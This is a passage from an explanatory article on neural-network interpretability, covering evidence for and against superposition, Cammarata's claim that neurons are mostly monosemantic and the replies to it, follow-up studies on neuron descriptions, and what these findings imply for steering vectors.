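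Even if error correction is the right explanation, the response varies between inputs. At every angle, the wealth and gender directions had a larger effect than random directions on at least 63% of the 30 texts, but on the rest, up to 37%, their effect was no larger.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

The error-correction argument assumes that language models use superposition. Most of the evidence for that is indirect, and much of it concerns neurons. A neuron is a unit in a layer's feed-forward step that computes one number from the activation. The layer multiplies that number by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Many neurons seem polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

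Superposition would explain this, because a network with more features than neurons has to make some features share neurons. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported clear examples of superposition in language models, along with neurons that had a single meaning. The other main evidence for superposition is that SAEs find interpretable directions. Shi and colleagues describe a result that weakens this evidence, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

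In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged the evidence from neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others had misread the classic examples. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of Cammarata's essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

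A second apparent example of how superposition works came in 2019, when Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread across several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons read it back out, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than a new reading of old examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After he applied later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons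 forced unrelated concepts together, those versions should instead have had the most arbitrary neurons.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He argues that many apparently unrelated responses developed from one original meaning. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

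Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single thing.

### Replies and follow-up studies

Some readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. The blogger thezvi objects that the two figures measure different things. The older figure uses a much stricter standard than having one main function. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, it counts the 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

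Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL for a comparison within the same model and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the result depends far more on how "one main meaning" is defined than on the sample size.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found that definition too loose and still considers several of the examples polysemantic. He also worries that a correct explanation of a neuron may be incomplete, because the neuron could play a different role in combination with others. In Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris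 Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides some of the missing measurements, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from strong activations. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

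They also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what strong activations do.

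In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's claim, but only for contributions on one input, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs.

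### What would change for steering vectors?

If Cammarata is right, researchers will have a better way to look for confounds. Part of any residual-stream activation is a sum of neuron outputs, so part of a difference-in-means vector is too:

v = Σ Δaⱼwⱼ + contributions from attention and from the input token

Here wⱼ is the output vector of neuron j, and Δaⱼ is the neuron's average activation on the positive texts minus its average on the negative ones. The sum covers all neurons in earlier layers, and wⱼ includes any rescaling of their outputs. If most neurons have one clear function, a researcher could list those with the largest contributions to see what the vector contains. In Yuan and Vlachos's vector, for instance, neurons that promote the word "contradiction" should be near the top of that list. Unlike SAE features, neurons do not change when someone trains a second dictionary. The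 attention terms would still need separate analysis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neuron output vectors steer about as well as trained methods, even though they chose the neurons without training on labelled examples. These vectors are further candidates for the same behaviours, so it is harder to show that any one vector is unique.

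The broadest behaviours might not be single features. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata suggests that "deception" is only a first approximation and that the parts of a model contributing to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure. A deception vector would then be a weighted sum of many smaller parts, with weights that depend on the examples, though it could still steer well.

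Even if every neuron were interpretable, there would still be superposition in the residual stream, where steering takes place. Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether feature directions overlap, not by what neurons respond to. Two perpendicular features can make every neuron polysemantic if their directions lie halfway between the neuron axes, and neurons with one meaning each can have overlapping output vectors. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 entries in each residual stream activation, so there are 192 neuron output vectors for every dimension. If many of these neurons write different things, their output vectors have to overlap, so steering would still cause interference. Interpretable neurons would not remove confounds or sampling noise either, because both come from the choice of examples.

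Cammarata's account is also compatible with the exponent results. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and barely responds to small inputs acts as a threshold along one direction, which would make the model less sensitive to mixtures. Measuring the exponent for neurons' output vectors would show whether later layers treat those directions as special too. If those exponents were clearly higher than the 2.42 for difference-in-means directions, neurons would be better candidates for the model's own features.
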